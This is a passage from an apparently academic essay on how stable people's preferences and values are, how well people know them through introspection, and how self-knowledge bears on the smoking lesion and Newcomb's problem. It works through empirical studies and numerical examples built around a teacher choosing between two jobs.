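These results could also arise because people in repeated markets adjust their bids towards the prices they have just seen, whatever those prices are, as Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden suggested in 2003. To test this, researchers can start groups from different arbitrary prices and give them the same experience. The groups should converge on similar prices if people are discovering their preferences, but each should settle near its own starting point if the market is shaping them. Ariely, Loewenstein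 and Prelec tried this with repeated auctions for listening to noise. Bids became more alike within each group, but groups with different anchors did not converge. Given how the simpler anchoring experiments have fared since, this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

Practice seems to steady people's answers. In 1999 Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely found that preferences in an unfamiliar area became more stable when people made choices, especially ones that took effort. But choosing can also temporarily change what people say matters to them. In a 2008 study by Dan Simon and colleagues, people chose between job offers that differed in features such as salary and commuting time. By the time they decided, they had come to care more about the strong points of the offer they preferred, but these shifts had largely faded when the researchers asked again after a delay.

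That fading is a problem for the view that people make up their preferences from nothing, because their answers had something to return to. It is also a problem for reading a person's values from her reasons at the moment of choice. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Simonson's shopper has a lasting tendency to sleep badly on hard pillows, but she still has to construct a preference between two pillows she has never tried. A long-standing taste is most likely to decide the matter when she has experience of the options and one of them clearly suits her better. The teacher has worked in a school before, but she has never lived near her parents as an adult, and she has never had to trade off the concerns on which her two jobs differ.

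### Telling change from noise

If the teacher answers the same questionnaire differently in March and June, her values need not have changed, since some of the difference may be random error. Researchers usually measure retest consistency by the correlation between many people's first and second answers. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 means that the first answers are no guide to the second. Under simple assumptions:

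observed correlation = reliability × true stability

Reliability is the share of the measured differences between people that does not come from random error. True stability is the correlation between two dates that researchers would find if they could measure everyone perfectly. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.60 and nobody changes, the observed correlation will be 0.60. If the observed correlation is 0.45 after five years, true stability is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, and people have changed much less than the raw figure suggests. The calculation assumes that errors on the two dates are unrelated. If people remember their old answers and repeat them, the errors are related and the calculation overstates stability.

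People's rankings of their values can be very noisy. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) asked people to rank ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power, by importance, and then to rank them again within minutes. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When the wording stayed the same, tau averaged 0.55, which means people ordered roughly 35 of the 45 possible pairs the same way both times. Across the whole ranking experiment, which included some people who saw reworded values the second time, 54% changed the value they put first.

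Hardly anyone changes their deepest concerns in five minutes. Another group repeatedly picked the most and least important values from short lists, and when the wording stayed the same, their answers agreed with a tau of 0.82. The values were the same, so the improvement came from the method of asking. Rewording had a larger effect than the method. When "benevolence" became "helpful, honest, forgiving", and the other values were reworded in the same way, agreement fell to 0.31 for ranking and 0.41 for the choices from short lists. Some of that fall may reflect a real difference in meaning, since a person can care about honesty without being especially forgiving.

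The largest body of retest evidence concerns people's willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. Their model separates random error from gradual change, and gave these reliabilities:

| Type of measure | Reliability | 95% interval |
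|---|---|---|
| What people say about their willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| How often they report risky activities | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Choices in experimental tasks, such as lotteries | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 |

The experimental tasks are the closest of the three to the choices that decision theorists write about, but they are by far the noisiest. Some reports of behaviour were much more reliable than the average for their type. Reliability was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for ethical risks. Smoking is a daily habit that people can easily report, so its stability may owe as much to addiction as to any settled view about danger.

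Different measures of risk preference also correlate only weakly with each other. The average correlation was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.19, and correlations between different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Noise can't fully explain this, because two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 could still correlate at up to √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, if they measured the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in correlations between measures. A person who drives fast may insure everything she owns, and there may be no single attitude to risk behind both habits. If so, it would be unwise to assign her one utility function from a few lottery choices, even if she answered every question perfectly.

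### What people value over decades

Values in the broader sense, such as the importance of tradition or of power over others, should last longer than a preference between two bets. Most researchers now sort these values into about ten types, using a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Stability can mean that people keep their order relative to one another, that the group's average stays the same, or that each person's own ratings stay the same. If three colleagues rate the importance of security at 3, 4 and 5, and ten years later at 5, 6 and 7, all of them have changed, but the retest correlation is 1 because their order and the gaps between them are the same. If their ratings had instead gone from 3, 4 and 5 to 5, 4 and 3, the average would have stayed at 4, although two of the three had changed by 2 points.

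A choice between a well-paid job and one near family depends more directly on how a person ranks their values. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years. The correlation between a person's ranking of nine values in 2008 and their ranking in 2020 averaged 0.61. Half of the people had correlations above 0.70, a quarter had correlations below 0.47, and a few had nearly reversed their rankings.

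The Dutch study also helps to separate lasting change from noise. The correlation for a given value across people averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Most of the disagreement between consecutive surveys must have been error or passing mood, because new, lasting changes of that size in each of the six intervals would have reduced the twelve-year correlation to about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives 0.83, a rough estimate of how much of people's relative standing persisted over the extra decade.

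Stability varies with age. In the Dutch study, the average correlation for a person's own ordering of values was 0.48 among millennials, the youngest group, and 0.64 among baby boomers. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues) found correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years among 465 high-school students. Average levels also change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that people's values kept changing until about age 40, based on two German surveys that ran for 18 and 26 years. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. The review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, which covers 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high stability in people's relative standing, even through potentially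 life-changing events, and small changes in level.

A person's most important values seem to be the most stable. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.55 for 20 values, against 0.75 for personality traits such as sociability. But near the 80th percentile of importance, where people gave a value high priority, it averaged 0.77, about the same as for traits. For the value of having wealth and resources, it was 0.92 near the 80th percentile and 0.25 near the 20th. Values of kindness and security did not follow this pattern, perhaps because social pressure leads nearly everyone to endorse them.

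These figures may overstate people's stability somewhat. Well over half of the original Australian sample had dropped out by the second measurement, and those who stayed were older. The comparison with personality is also unsettled. *Stability and change in values* (Jin, 2010), an earlier meta-analysis, concluded that values are *more* stable than traits, but it grouped values differently, into categories such as intrinsic and status values, and the two studies may not have measured the same thing. Still, the teacher has good reason to expect family to keep its place among her values over the next two years if she has always put it far above everything else, and much less reason if it is somewhere in the middle of her list.

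### Changes of preference that are not learning

A person can change her mind about a job without changing what she values. If the teacher turns against the city job because she has learned that city rents have doubled, she still wants money as much as before, but now knows the job would leave her with less of it. Leonard Savage's version of decision theory easily accounts for this. She ranks the jobs differently because her probabilities have changed, while her utilities for the possible outcomes have stayed the same.

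Now suppose that she learns no new facts but gradually comes to care less about money and more about her parents. Two utility functions introduced earlier can represent her preferences before and after this change. The one with more weight on money gave the city job 8 and the village job 5, and the one with more weight on family gave them 3 and 7. Her ranking reverses although her beliefs about both jobs stay the same. Philosophers call this a fundamental change of preference, because it doesn't derive from a change in her beliefs about how to get something else she wants.

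Some economists doubt that such changes happen. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as the same for everyone and constant over time. If someone comes to love opera, Stigler and Becker would say that she always wanted musical enjoyment and that practice has made her better at getting it from opera. The approach has led economists to look for causes where they might have stopped at "tastes differ". But for any change of preference, a theorist can suppose a deeper preference that stayed the same, and no evidence could then show that a fundamental preference had changed. A similar problem arises when shoppers count as maximising whatever they do.

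The long surveys do not settle this dispute, because a man who rates security higher at 40 than at 20 may value it more, or he may have lost a job in between and learned how bad that is. The distinction matters most when he looks back at his younger self. If he learned something, his younger self was mistaken and would have agreed with him given the facts. But if his values changed, his younger self made no mistake, and perhaps nothing either could tell the other would make them agree.

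### Expecting to stay the same

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some to report how their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others to predict how these would change in the next ten. At almost every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. Quoidbach and his colleagues called this the "end of history illusion". In one of their studies, people were willing to pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years ago.

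The comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. To address this, Quoidbach and his colleagues used a separate American survey that had measured the same people's personalities ten years apart. The changes it recorded were larger than the changes people predicted. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because noise makes people seem to change more between two surveys than they really do, but doesn't inflate a forecast made in one sitting in the same way.

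People may also forecast no change because they can't tell which way they will change. Suppose a woman is sure her values will shift but has no idea in which direction. If a researcher asks her to fill in a questionnaire as she will in ten years, her best guess for each item may be her present answer, so she will appear to predict no change even though she expects some. The results may also depend on what people are asked to forecast. Harris and Busseri looked for the illusion in Americans' life satisfaction in 2019 and did not find it. The concert prices are suggestive, but people may have tired of a band they have already seen. It seems safest to conclude that people rarely allow for changes in their tastes when they plan, and to leave open how accurate they would be if asked directly how much change to expect.

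### Choosing when the choice will change one's values

Some choices change the preferences of the person making them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives the example of becoming a parent. People who have never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for them, and having one may also change what they care about most. In Paul's view, they can't assign a utility to parenthood by imagining it, so they can't decide in the way decision theory seems to require. She suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking instead whether they want to discover who they will become.

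One reply, defended by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is that someone deciding whether to have a child can estimate the utility of parenthood without imagining it. She can treat her future utility as one more thing she is unsure about, and use evidence such as reports from parents who were like her before they had children. Paul objects that a person who follows the statistics against her own sense of what she wants is no longer living authentically. But people rely on such evidence for other serious decisions, including whether to have an operation whose after-effects they have never felt. The objection seems stronger when the experience has already changed the values of the people reporting it, since a parent's delight in parenthood may be part of the change that the chooser is unsure she wants.

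That leaves the question of whose values should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person treat her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group making a joint decision. She gives each self a weight and adds up the weighted utilities. Suppose the teacher now cares more about money and will go on doing so in the city, but would come to care more about family if she moved to the village. Counting only her present and future selves, and weighting them equally:

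City job: ½ × 8 + ½ × 8 = 8

Village job: ½ × 5 + ½ × 7 = 6

She should take the city job, though she would be glad to have the village job if she took it. This result depends on comparing her current utilities with her later ones, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not justify. The numbers in her later, family-minded utility function could all be doubled, to 6 for the city job and 14 for the village job, and still represent the same preferences. The village job would then score ½ × 5 + ½ × 14 = 9.5, more than the city job. Pettigrew therefore needs a common scale for her different selves. One way to build it is to measure everything against something she values equally before and after the change, such as relief from a toothache, but this works only if there is such a thing.

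Even with a common scale, the method can favour changes that few people would welcome. If a pill made the teacher care intensely about counting blades of grass, her future self would easily get much of what she wanted. Pettigrew allows the weights to differ, so the teacher can give less weight to a future self with whom she would have little in common. But if she gives that self no weight, she is choosing by her present values alone, and would have to reject even changes that she would later endorse for good reasons. People also differ in how much weight they think a future self deserves, and the teacher may change her mind about this after she has moved.

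## How accurately people know what they value

When the teacher takes a job, there are at least four things she might know about herself: which job she prefers, how strongly she prefers it, which features of the jobs influenced her choice, and what she cares about in the long run. She could know some of these without knowing the others. For example, she might be right that she wants the city job but wrong to think the salary has nothing to do with it.

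To test how accurately people know what they value, researchers need a measure that does not depend on what people report. They can test which features influence people's choices by varying a feature and seeing whether the choices change. Preferences are harder to measure independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that philosophers do not generally accept any measure of attitudes as overriding what people say about them. Psychologists have tried indirect measures, such as how quickly people sort pleasant and unpleasant words after seeing a face, but they disagree about whether these uncover attitudes that people cannot report. Most of the evidence is therefore about features, and much less is about lasting concerns or how strong a preference is.

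### Reasons that do not match the causes

The best-known sceptics are the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their most famous study, researchers in a shopping centre asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, according to the blog post *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Davies (2017), in *Self-knowledge, Deliberation, and Memory*, reports that nobody mentioned the stockings' position unprompted, and that nearly everyone denied it could have affected them.

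Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with everyday theories about why people like things. Quality is a plausible reason for liking stockings and position is not, so people cite quality. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, but even then they have only applied a theory that happens to be right. If this view is right, a stranger with the same everyday theories should explain a person's choice as well as that person can, which researchers can test.

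Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in 1977 by asking people to judge a job applicant from a written file. Some files mentioned that the applicant had spilled coffee at the interview, and some participants were told they would meet her later. Expecting to meet her had a large effect on how flexible people thought she was, but they denied that it did. They also said the coffee had changed how sympathetic she seemed, when it had made no difference. Other people, who only guessed how such facts would affect someone, gave much the same answers. Critics objected that the statistical tests were unsuitable, and they reanalysed the data and found clear signs that participants did know something about what had influenced them.

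People can also get the direction of an influence wrong. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched one of two interviews with a college instructor who had a European accent and was either friendly or cold. Students who saw the friendly version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group thought they disliked him partly because of his accent, but his coldness had made them dislike the accent.

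These studies test whether people know which features influenced them, and the stocking study may not test that well. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that shoppers may have looked from left to right and switched to each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Position would then have affected the result only through the order in which they looked, and a shopper could truthfully deny that she cared about position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the researchers asked about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the deciding itself. Nisbett and Wilson thought people could know their attitudes with "near certainty", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

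Some of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed cast doubt on that too. In one, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, yet they reported being just as afraid. In another, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people chose to write an essay against their own opinion and moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People who had not changed their minds remembered their old opinions accurately. If this happens outside the laboratory, someone who says she has always put her family first may have started to do so recently.

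### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. On a few trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed only 28% of these switches. When they missed one, they often explained the choice as fluently as if it had been theirs. One man said he had picked the woman in the photograph "because I love blondes", although he had chosen a woman with dark hair.

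Johansson and his colleagues called this "choice blindness". The blonde remark cannot describe the man's real reason, but many other answers were vague enough to fit either face. In 13% of the explanations they gave after missing a switch, people cited a feature that only the rejected face had, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Davies puts the figure at 72%, but that is also the share of switches that people missed, so it may be a mix-up. The psychologists found no systematic differences in length, emotion, detail or signs of confidence between explanations given after switched and unswitched trials. This suggests, but does not prove, that people also invented some of their explanations when no switch had occurred.

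Davies describes later experiments in which people also missed switches between things they had tasted or smelled. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and a colleague gave people a survey of moral opinions that secretly reversed two of their answers. If someone had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale, the answer she then read aloud said they should be permitted to. Of the people surveyed, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

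Some people may have noticed and been too polite or embarrassed to say so, which could explain some of the result but is unlikely to explain most of it. After the moral survey, the researchers interviewed people and gave them several chances to report anything odd, with stronger hints each time. They intended the interview to overcount detections.

A better objection is that people forget their choices. A person who has glanced at two strangers may not remember which one she picked, and she can reasonably trust the photograph in her hand or the mark on her form. She could forget her choice and still know what she likes. If she liked both faces, her reasons for liking the one she was handed could also be sincere and correct. Davies adds that people don't normally store the deciding factors behind an attitude, so asking them to recall those factors encourages guessing. Forgetting explains the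 moral survey less well, because someone with a firm view on surveillance can see that the answer in front of her is wrong without remembering the one she gave.

In 2014 the philosopher Dominic Lopes considered two explanations. One is that people always choose first and find reasons afterwards, so the card trick only reveals what they normally do. The other, which he favours, is that believing they chose a face leads people to prefer it, and their reasons then fit the new preference. If Lopes is right, the man who praised the blonde woman knew which face he preferred by then, and was wrong only about how long he had preferred it. This is close to the view that people construct preferences as they answer, and it would help to explain why the effect appears so often in low-stakes choices.

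### Comparing reports with a hundred choices

Neither the stocking study nor the card trick measures how much people get right. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They asked Americans to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing, and those who chose between films later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they chose, but they learned only after the last choice that they would have to report it.

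The standard model of such choices gives each attribute a weight, w, and each option a score, x, on that attribute. An option's overall value is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

The weights run from −1 to 1, since some attributes, such as traffic, may count against a home. Morris and colleagues assumed that people usually choose the option with the higher value but sometimes slip:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

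A high β means the person rarely chooses the home she values less. If β is 5 and home A is better by 0.3, she will choose A about 82% of the time. A computer can then search for the weights that make her 100 actual choices most likely.

People also take shortcuts, and Morris and colleagues fitted models for those as well. Someone might decide by a single attribute, give the same weight to every attribute she considers, or look only at which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including fully weighing every attribute. Only 40% of people weighed everything in full. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people's reports look less accurate than they were. Morris and colleagues also tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified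 the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered and said which shortcuts they had used. The results were:

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported with fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
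| Named their method fully correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Random guessing among the six methods would be right 17% of the time, so people did two to three times better than chance. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high without those people.

To find out whether strangers could do as well, Morris and colleagues showed each of several hundred observers all 100 choices made by one participant, and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was roughly 0.63 for homes, which was 0.17 lower than the choosers', and roughly 0.32 for films, which was 0.25 lower. Choosers were also better at naming the method they had used. This is strong evidence against the claim that people know their reasons only as an outsider would. It doesn't quite prove that they introspect, because they may have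 relied on memories of earlier choices or on ideas about themselves that observers did not share. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, sex and similar traits.

Morris and colleagues described the experiment on homes to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated the correlation for the weights. Their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The specialists' average prediction for the choice of method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

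People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires on how reflective people think they are did not predict their accuracy, so someone's confidence in her self-knowledge seems to be a poor guide to how much she has. Some of the variation may be noise, since each person's correlation was calculated from only nine attributes.

### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) drew a much gloomier conclusion from a similar experiment in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. They asked people to choose 14 times among three imaginary high schools, which differed in seven features such as graduation rate and test results. People then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature, and Cash and Oppenheimer estimated the actual percentages from the choices. The average correlation between the stated and estimated percentages was 0.52 in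 a general sample and 0.54 among 202 parents of high-school-age children. It was slightly lower when the features included crime and emotional support, and when people also saw an overall grade for each school.

Cash and Oppenheimer report that earlier studies, which measured people's weights in two ways, usually found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. Their own results are well within that range. Even perfect self-knowledge would not have produced a correlation of 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated percentages exactly, the correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8. Real people make mistakes that the simulated ones did not, so the highest correlation they could reach is probably somewhat lower.

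The gap still matters in practice, because in 16% to 21% of the choices, a person's stated percentages would have led to a different school from the percentages estimated from her choices. Cash and Oppenheimer infer that parents are likely to look for the wrong information and choose unsuitable schools. That goes further than the evidence, because a mismatch does not show whether the statement or the choices were mistaken. A mother who says that test results mattered most may have misreported her reasons, or she may have been distracted by the other columns in the table and would stand by her statement if someone showed her the difference.

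### Why the two results differ

The two sets of correlations also answer different questions. Morris and colleagues took one person at a time and asked whether she gave higher ratings to the attributes that had mattered more to her. Cash and Oppenheimer took one feature at a time and asked whether the people who claimed to care about it more than others did so. Suppose three parents weigh exam results, distance and sport as follows:

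| | Actual weights (%) | Reported weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 50, 30, 20 | 60, 25, 15 |
| Second parent | 55, 27, 18 | 55, 27, 18 |
| Third parent | 60, 25, 15 | 50, 30, 20 |

Each parent knows that exam results matter most to her and sport least, and the correlation within each row is at least 0.99. But the parent who cares most about exam results reports the lowest figure for them, and the one who cares least reports the highest, so the correlation across parents for exam results is −1. People can therefore know the order of their own concerns very well and still have little idea how those concerns compare with other people's, so the results of the two studies are less contradictory than they look.

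The number of choices also matters, because a hundred choices reveal a person's weights more precisely than 14 do and give her more chances to settle on a rule and notice she is following it. In Morris and colleagues' study, people did worse with films, where only 15% used a single attribute.

The sceptical experiments differ from both in a more basic way, in that shoppers had no list of attributes with "position" on it. In the studies of homes and schools, a table labelled everything that could influence the choice, and people reported on those influences minutes later. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports under these conditions, but if the observer results hold up, they were wrong to think that an outsider would be just as accurate. Someone choosing a real home may be swayed by the smell of the hallway or the charm of the agent, and neither Morris's nor Cash's results show that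 she would know it.

Morris and colleagues accept this limit, and add that the weights people use in an artificial task may differ from those they would use in life. A participant who decides in the first five minutes to choose by size alone, and reports this correctly an hour later, knows a rule that she made up for the task. She may not know how much size will matter to her after a year in a small home. These experiments test whether people know what influenced some of their recent choices, and only indirectly whether they know their lasting concerns.

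### Knowing the order of one's concerns but not the trade-offs

Even a perfect correlation would not mean that a person knows how much of one thing she would give up for another. Suppose the teacher's real weights are 0.8 for salary, 0.4 for closeness to her parents and 0.2 for small classes, and she reports 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Each reported weight is half the real one plus 0.2, so the correlation is exactly 1. But she thinks salary matters to her one and a half times as much as closeness, when it really matters twice as much.

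Let the city job be better on salary by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the village job be better on closeness by 0.9, with class sizes equal. Her real weights favour the city:

City's advantage: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

Village's advantage: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The weights she reports favour the village:

City's advantage: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

Village's advantage: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The teacher's reported weights are off by 0.1 on average. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the average error was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, so she knows her own values slightly better than a typical participant but would still give herself the wrong advice. This happens only when the options are close, which is also when people are most likely to ask themselves what they want.

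Knowing how strongly one prefers an option requires the same kind of precision. Morris and colleagues mention studies in which people's confidence in a choice often tracked how good the choice was, so people seem to have some sense of when a decision is close. But sensing that two jobs are close is much less precise than knowing that one of them has a utility of 0.75. David Lewis accepted that people can be only partly rational and lack full knowledge of their own desires, and this evidence suggests that most people are like that.

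### Values as something one has evidence about

The evidence so far has concerned choices that people had just made. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I was wrong" is talking about something longer-lasting, and she treats it as a matter of fact that she was mistaken about. The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell take such statements seriously. They propose that people have uncertain beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs in response to evidence, much as they revise beliefs about the weather. In their proposal, the evidence is reward, meaning the brain signals that make an experience feel good or bad.

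In one of their examples, a person tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them, and concludes that they are worth eating. When she learns that they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. Later she reflects that she would feel disgust at putting any insect in her mouth, so her disgust is little evidence of whether she values the dish, and she raises her opinion again.

The last step is ordinary reasoning about probabilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she truly dislikes the dish and, independently, a 1/2 chance that she has an automatic aversion to insects, and that either would cause disgust. Disgust is then certain unless both are absent, so it has a probability of 3/4. When she feels it, the probability that she truly dislikes the dish rises to

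(1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3

If she then becomes sure that she has the automatic aversion, the probability falls back to 1/2, because she would have felt disgust either way.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) argues that a person's values exist to the extent that a single consistent set of them would neatly explain the rewards she feels. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to a video of a computer-generated object. The object doesn't exist outside the video, but a viewer can still notice a scratch on it that she had missed, and correctly predict that the scratch will be there in the next shot. Similarly, a person may discover that she cares less about power than she believed, from the unease she has always felt when she imagined trampling on others to get it.

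The proposal also distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. If old age or pregnancy causes a lasting change in a person's rewards, her values have changed. If her rewards follow the same pattern and she has only now noticed it, her beliefs have changed. If a drug makes her feel wonderful for an hour, she can treat the feeling as a fault in the reward signal, just as she would assume a television was faulty if half the screen turned blue.

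Critics object that this assumes people have fixed values to learn about. A person who tries escamoles for the first time learns what they taste like, but it is hard to say what would make it true that she liked them all along. Someone who outgrows the ideals of her youth may simply have changed. Learning about something also suggests that one's beliefs are getting closer to the truth about it, and there may be no set of values that a person's desires are getting closer to. She may even settle what she wants by deciding, when there was no answer to discover beforehand.

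Wentworth and Lorell partly accept this. They claim that people reason *as though* they had definite values to learn about, and they allow that a person's rewards may not fit any consistent pattern, in which case the sceptic is right about her. On their account, whether someone has values is an empirical question, which is an advantage over theories that assume she does. But nobody has yet measured a person's rewards well enough to answer it, and the boa constrictor experiment suggests that people may not even report their own fear correctly.

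It is also hard to decide which rewards to count. One person says that a drug hijacks her, and another says that it is the best thing in her life. Both may have felt the same rush, so we cannot tell from the rush alone which of them is right about her values. A reader of the essay raised a similar problem about rats that find salt unpleasant until their bodies run short of it and then seek it out. They may have come to value salt, or they may have valued a healthy balance all along. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the better description is the one that covers all the rewards most compactly. Sometimes two descriptions do this about equally well. If the teacher moves to the village and is happier there than she expected, she may have discovered how much her family always mattered to her, or living near them may have made them matter more.

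## How knowing your own desires changes Newcomb's problem

A woman who notices how often she reaches for a cigarette learns something about how much she wants one. If the desire is a sign of an inherited illness, she also learns something about her chances of having it. But if she already knew how strong the desire was, she learns nothing more about either by smoking. Some defenders of evidential decision theory use this point to argue that a person who knows her own mind well enough will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if she follows the evidential rule.

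### A gene for craving and cancer

Smoking causes lung cancer. But in 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to consider whether a single gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop the disease, as Jeffrey recounts in the chapter *Decision*. Philosophers still use the idea because it has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with a gene in place of the predictor.

Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both lung cancer and a craving for cigarettes. Half of all people have the craving. Of those who crave cigarettes, 90% smoke and 80% have the gene. Of those who don't, 10% smoke and 10% have the gene. Suppose also that among people who crave cigarettes, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the gene, and that the same is true among people who don't. A population of 1,000 then looks like this:

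| | Smokers | Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crave cigarettes | 450 | 360 | 50 | 40 |
| Don't crave them | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| Everyone | 500 | 365 | 500 | 85 |

The gene is present in 73% of smokers and 17% of non-smokers. For someone who has no idea whether she has the craving, smoking is therefore bad news. If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 to her and having the gene costs her 10, the evidential values are:

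V(smoke) = 1 − 0.73 × 10 = −6.3

V(abstain) = −0.17 × 10 = −1.7

Under evidential decision theory, she should abstain, even though abstaining cannot change her genes. In a passage quoted in *Egan and Agents*, David Lewis accused the theory of "managing the news" in such cases and compared this to an ostrich's behaviour. A causal decision theorist would smoke, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene.

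Now suppose she notices that she craves cigarettes. Only the first row of the table applies to her, and in that row 80% of the smokers and 80% of the non-smokers have the gene.

V(smoke) = 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7

V(abstain) = −0.8 × 10 = −8

Her prospects are worse than she thought, but smoking is now the better choice on the evidential rule too. If she had noticed that she had no craving, the chance of the gene would have been 10% whether or not she smoked, and smoking would again have been better by 1. Knowing whether she has the craving screens off smoking from the gene, which means that whether she smokes gives her no further evidence about the gene.

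Philosophers call an inner sign like this craving a "tickle". The name comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about what the predictor did.

### From one craving to everything she believes and wants

Most people who face Newcomb's problem would feel no such tickle. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational chooser always has a substitute in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He called this knowledge a "metatickle".

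His argument starts from the predictor's success. If the predictor is reliable and her choice cannot affect the forecast, some earlier fact about her presumably explains both. It might be a trait that she showed as a child. Eells assumed that such a fact can lead a rational person to take one box only by giving her beliefs and desires that make taking one box look best. Two people with the same beliefs and desires would then be equally likely to take one box, whether or not they shared the trait. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let T be a full description of the chooser's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, and A her act. Eells's assumption is that

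P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

So if she knows T, learning about C would not help her to predict her act. Evidence of this kind works in both directions, so learning about her act would not tell her anything about C. Her act was evidence about the state of the box, S, only because it was evidence about C. Therefore

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

The only difference between evidential and causal decision theory is that the first weighs outcomes by P(S | A) and the second by P(S). These probabilities are equal for someone who knows T, so each act has the same value under both theories, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

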